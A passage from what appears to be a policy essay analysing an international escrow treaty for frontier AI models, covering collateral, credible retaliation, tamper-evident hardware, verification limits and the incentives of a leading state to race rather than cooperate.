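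Small steps reduce this danger only if no single step changes the balance of power much. Fearon finds that concessions that shift power lead to war only when even the smallest possible one causes a sudden jump in military strength. A thousand chips probably would not cause such a jump, but the first model able to automate AI research might.

### Collateral and agreed retaliation

Collateral held abroad can offset gains from a breach that instalments cannot. In the example, a permanent block gains A 60 after retaliation, so A would need to deposit at least 60. If A thought the host country was only 75% likely to hand the money over, the deposit would have to be at least 80. It would also have to grow with the value of the model, and A might refuse to deposit enough to cover a technology it considered decisive.

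The treaty must also specify who receives forfeited collateral. If B receives it, B is compensated but has a reason to accuse A falsely. If it goes to a charity or an international fund, B has less reason to lie but gets nothing for its loss.

Agreed retaliation requires less in advance but is harder to believe. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed to prevent a breach, both sides may prefer that it not be carried out. He therefore advises tying threats to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would adjust aid to reward countries with sound policies and penalise others. But it had not settled how much aid each country would get before adjustment, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone.

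An escrow treaty could tie the penalty to an event equally visible to everyone, such as a key share not arriving by noon on the release date. The penalty could start small and grow every week, giving the other states a chance to show that they are serious about enforcing it.

The states that retaliate must also prefer retaliating to doing nothing. In Gan's example they do, because resuming development gives a country 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But if A blocked B's model, neutral State C might only lose by imposing sanctions on A, because C was never going to receive the model.

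### Whether raising the cost is enough

Ansari would settle for hardware that makes tampering visible and rely on other states to deter it. Aarne and Petrie's model supports this if detection is quick and the gain from tampering is moderate. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, disagree and want chips to prevent violations, because a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless. They also note that nuclear inspectors can schedule visits based on how long a country would need to make a weapon, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to do the same.

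That uncertainty also affects the seizure test. B may believe it can open the lock in six months when the designers are counting on two years, and it will act on its own estimate.

Other writers doubt that a great power would obey such limits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that no authority can enforce AI agreements between states, that verification is impossible and that each state has an overwhelming incentive to defect. Harack and colleagues disagree about verification, concluding that states could check compliance with rules for data centres after a few years of serious work. They do not claim that enforcement built into the hardware alone would make an agreement politically credible.

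Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that states will get around any single point of control, citing chip smuggling and the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were responses to American restrictions that China had never agreed to, so they are weaker evidence about an escrow that both sides had accepted. The paper also warns that controls last only while Washington or Beijing wants to maintain them. This is more relevant to escrow, because A could likewise stop maintaining B's access.

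A state may also make the lock irrelevant without breaking it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which dangerous AI needs so little compute that a policy stops working. If B could build a similar model on a few unregistered chips, it would have no need to attack the escrow, and a promise to keep the escrowed model locked would protect nobody.

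Delay and cost seem to be enough to protect against seizure when models become outdated quickly, other states can respond in time, and the attacker does not expect a decisive advantage. They are not enough to stop A from blocking the model's release. That requires neutral custodians who can release the model without A's cooperation, or collateral that A would not want to lose.

Persuading a great power to sign may be harder still. According to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. Verification could address that concern, but a leading state that expects to win the race has a separate reason to refuse. With an 80% chance of winning, a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to A, compared with 1 for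 cooperating, so B would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08. If the prize is 2, racing is worth 1.44, and B may have nothing valuable enough to offer.
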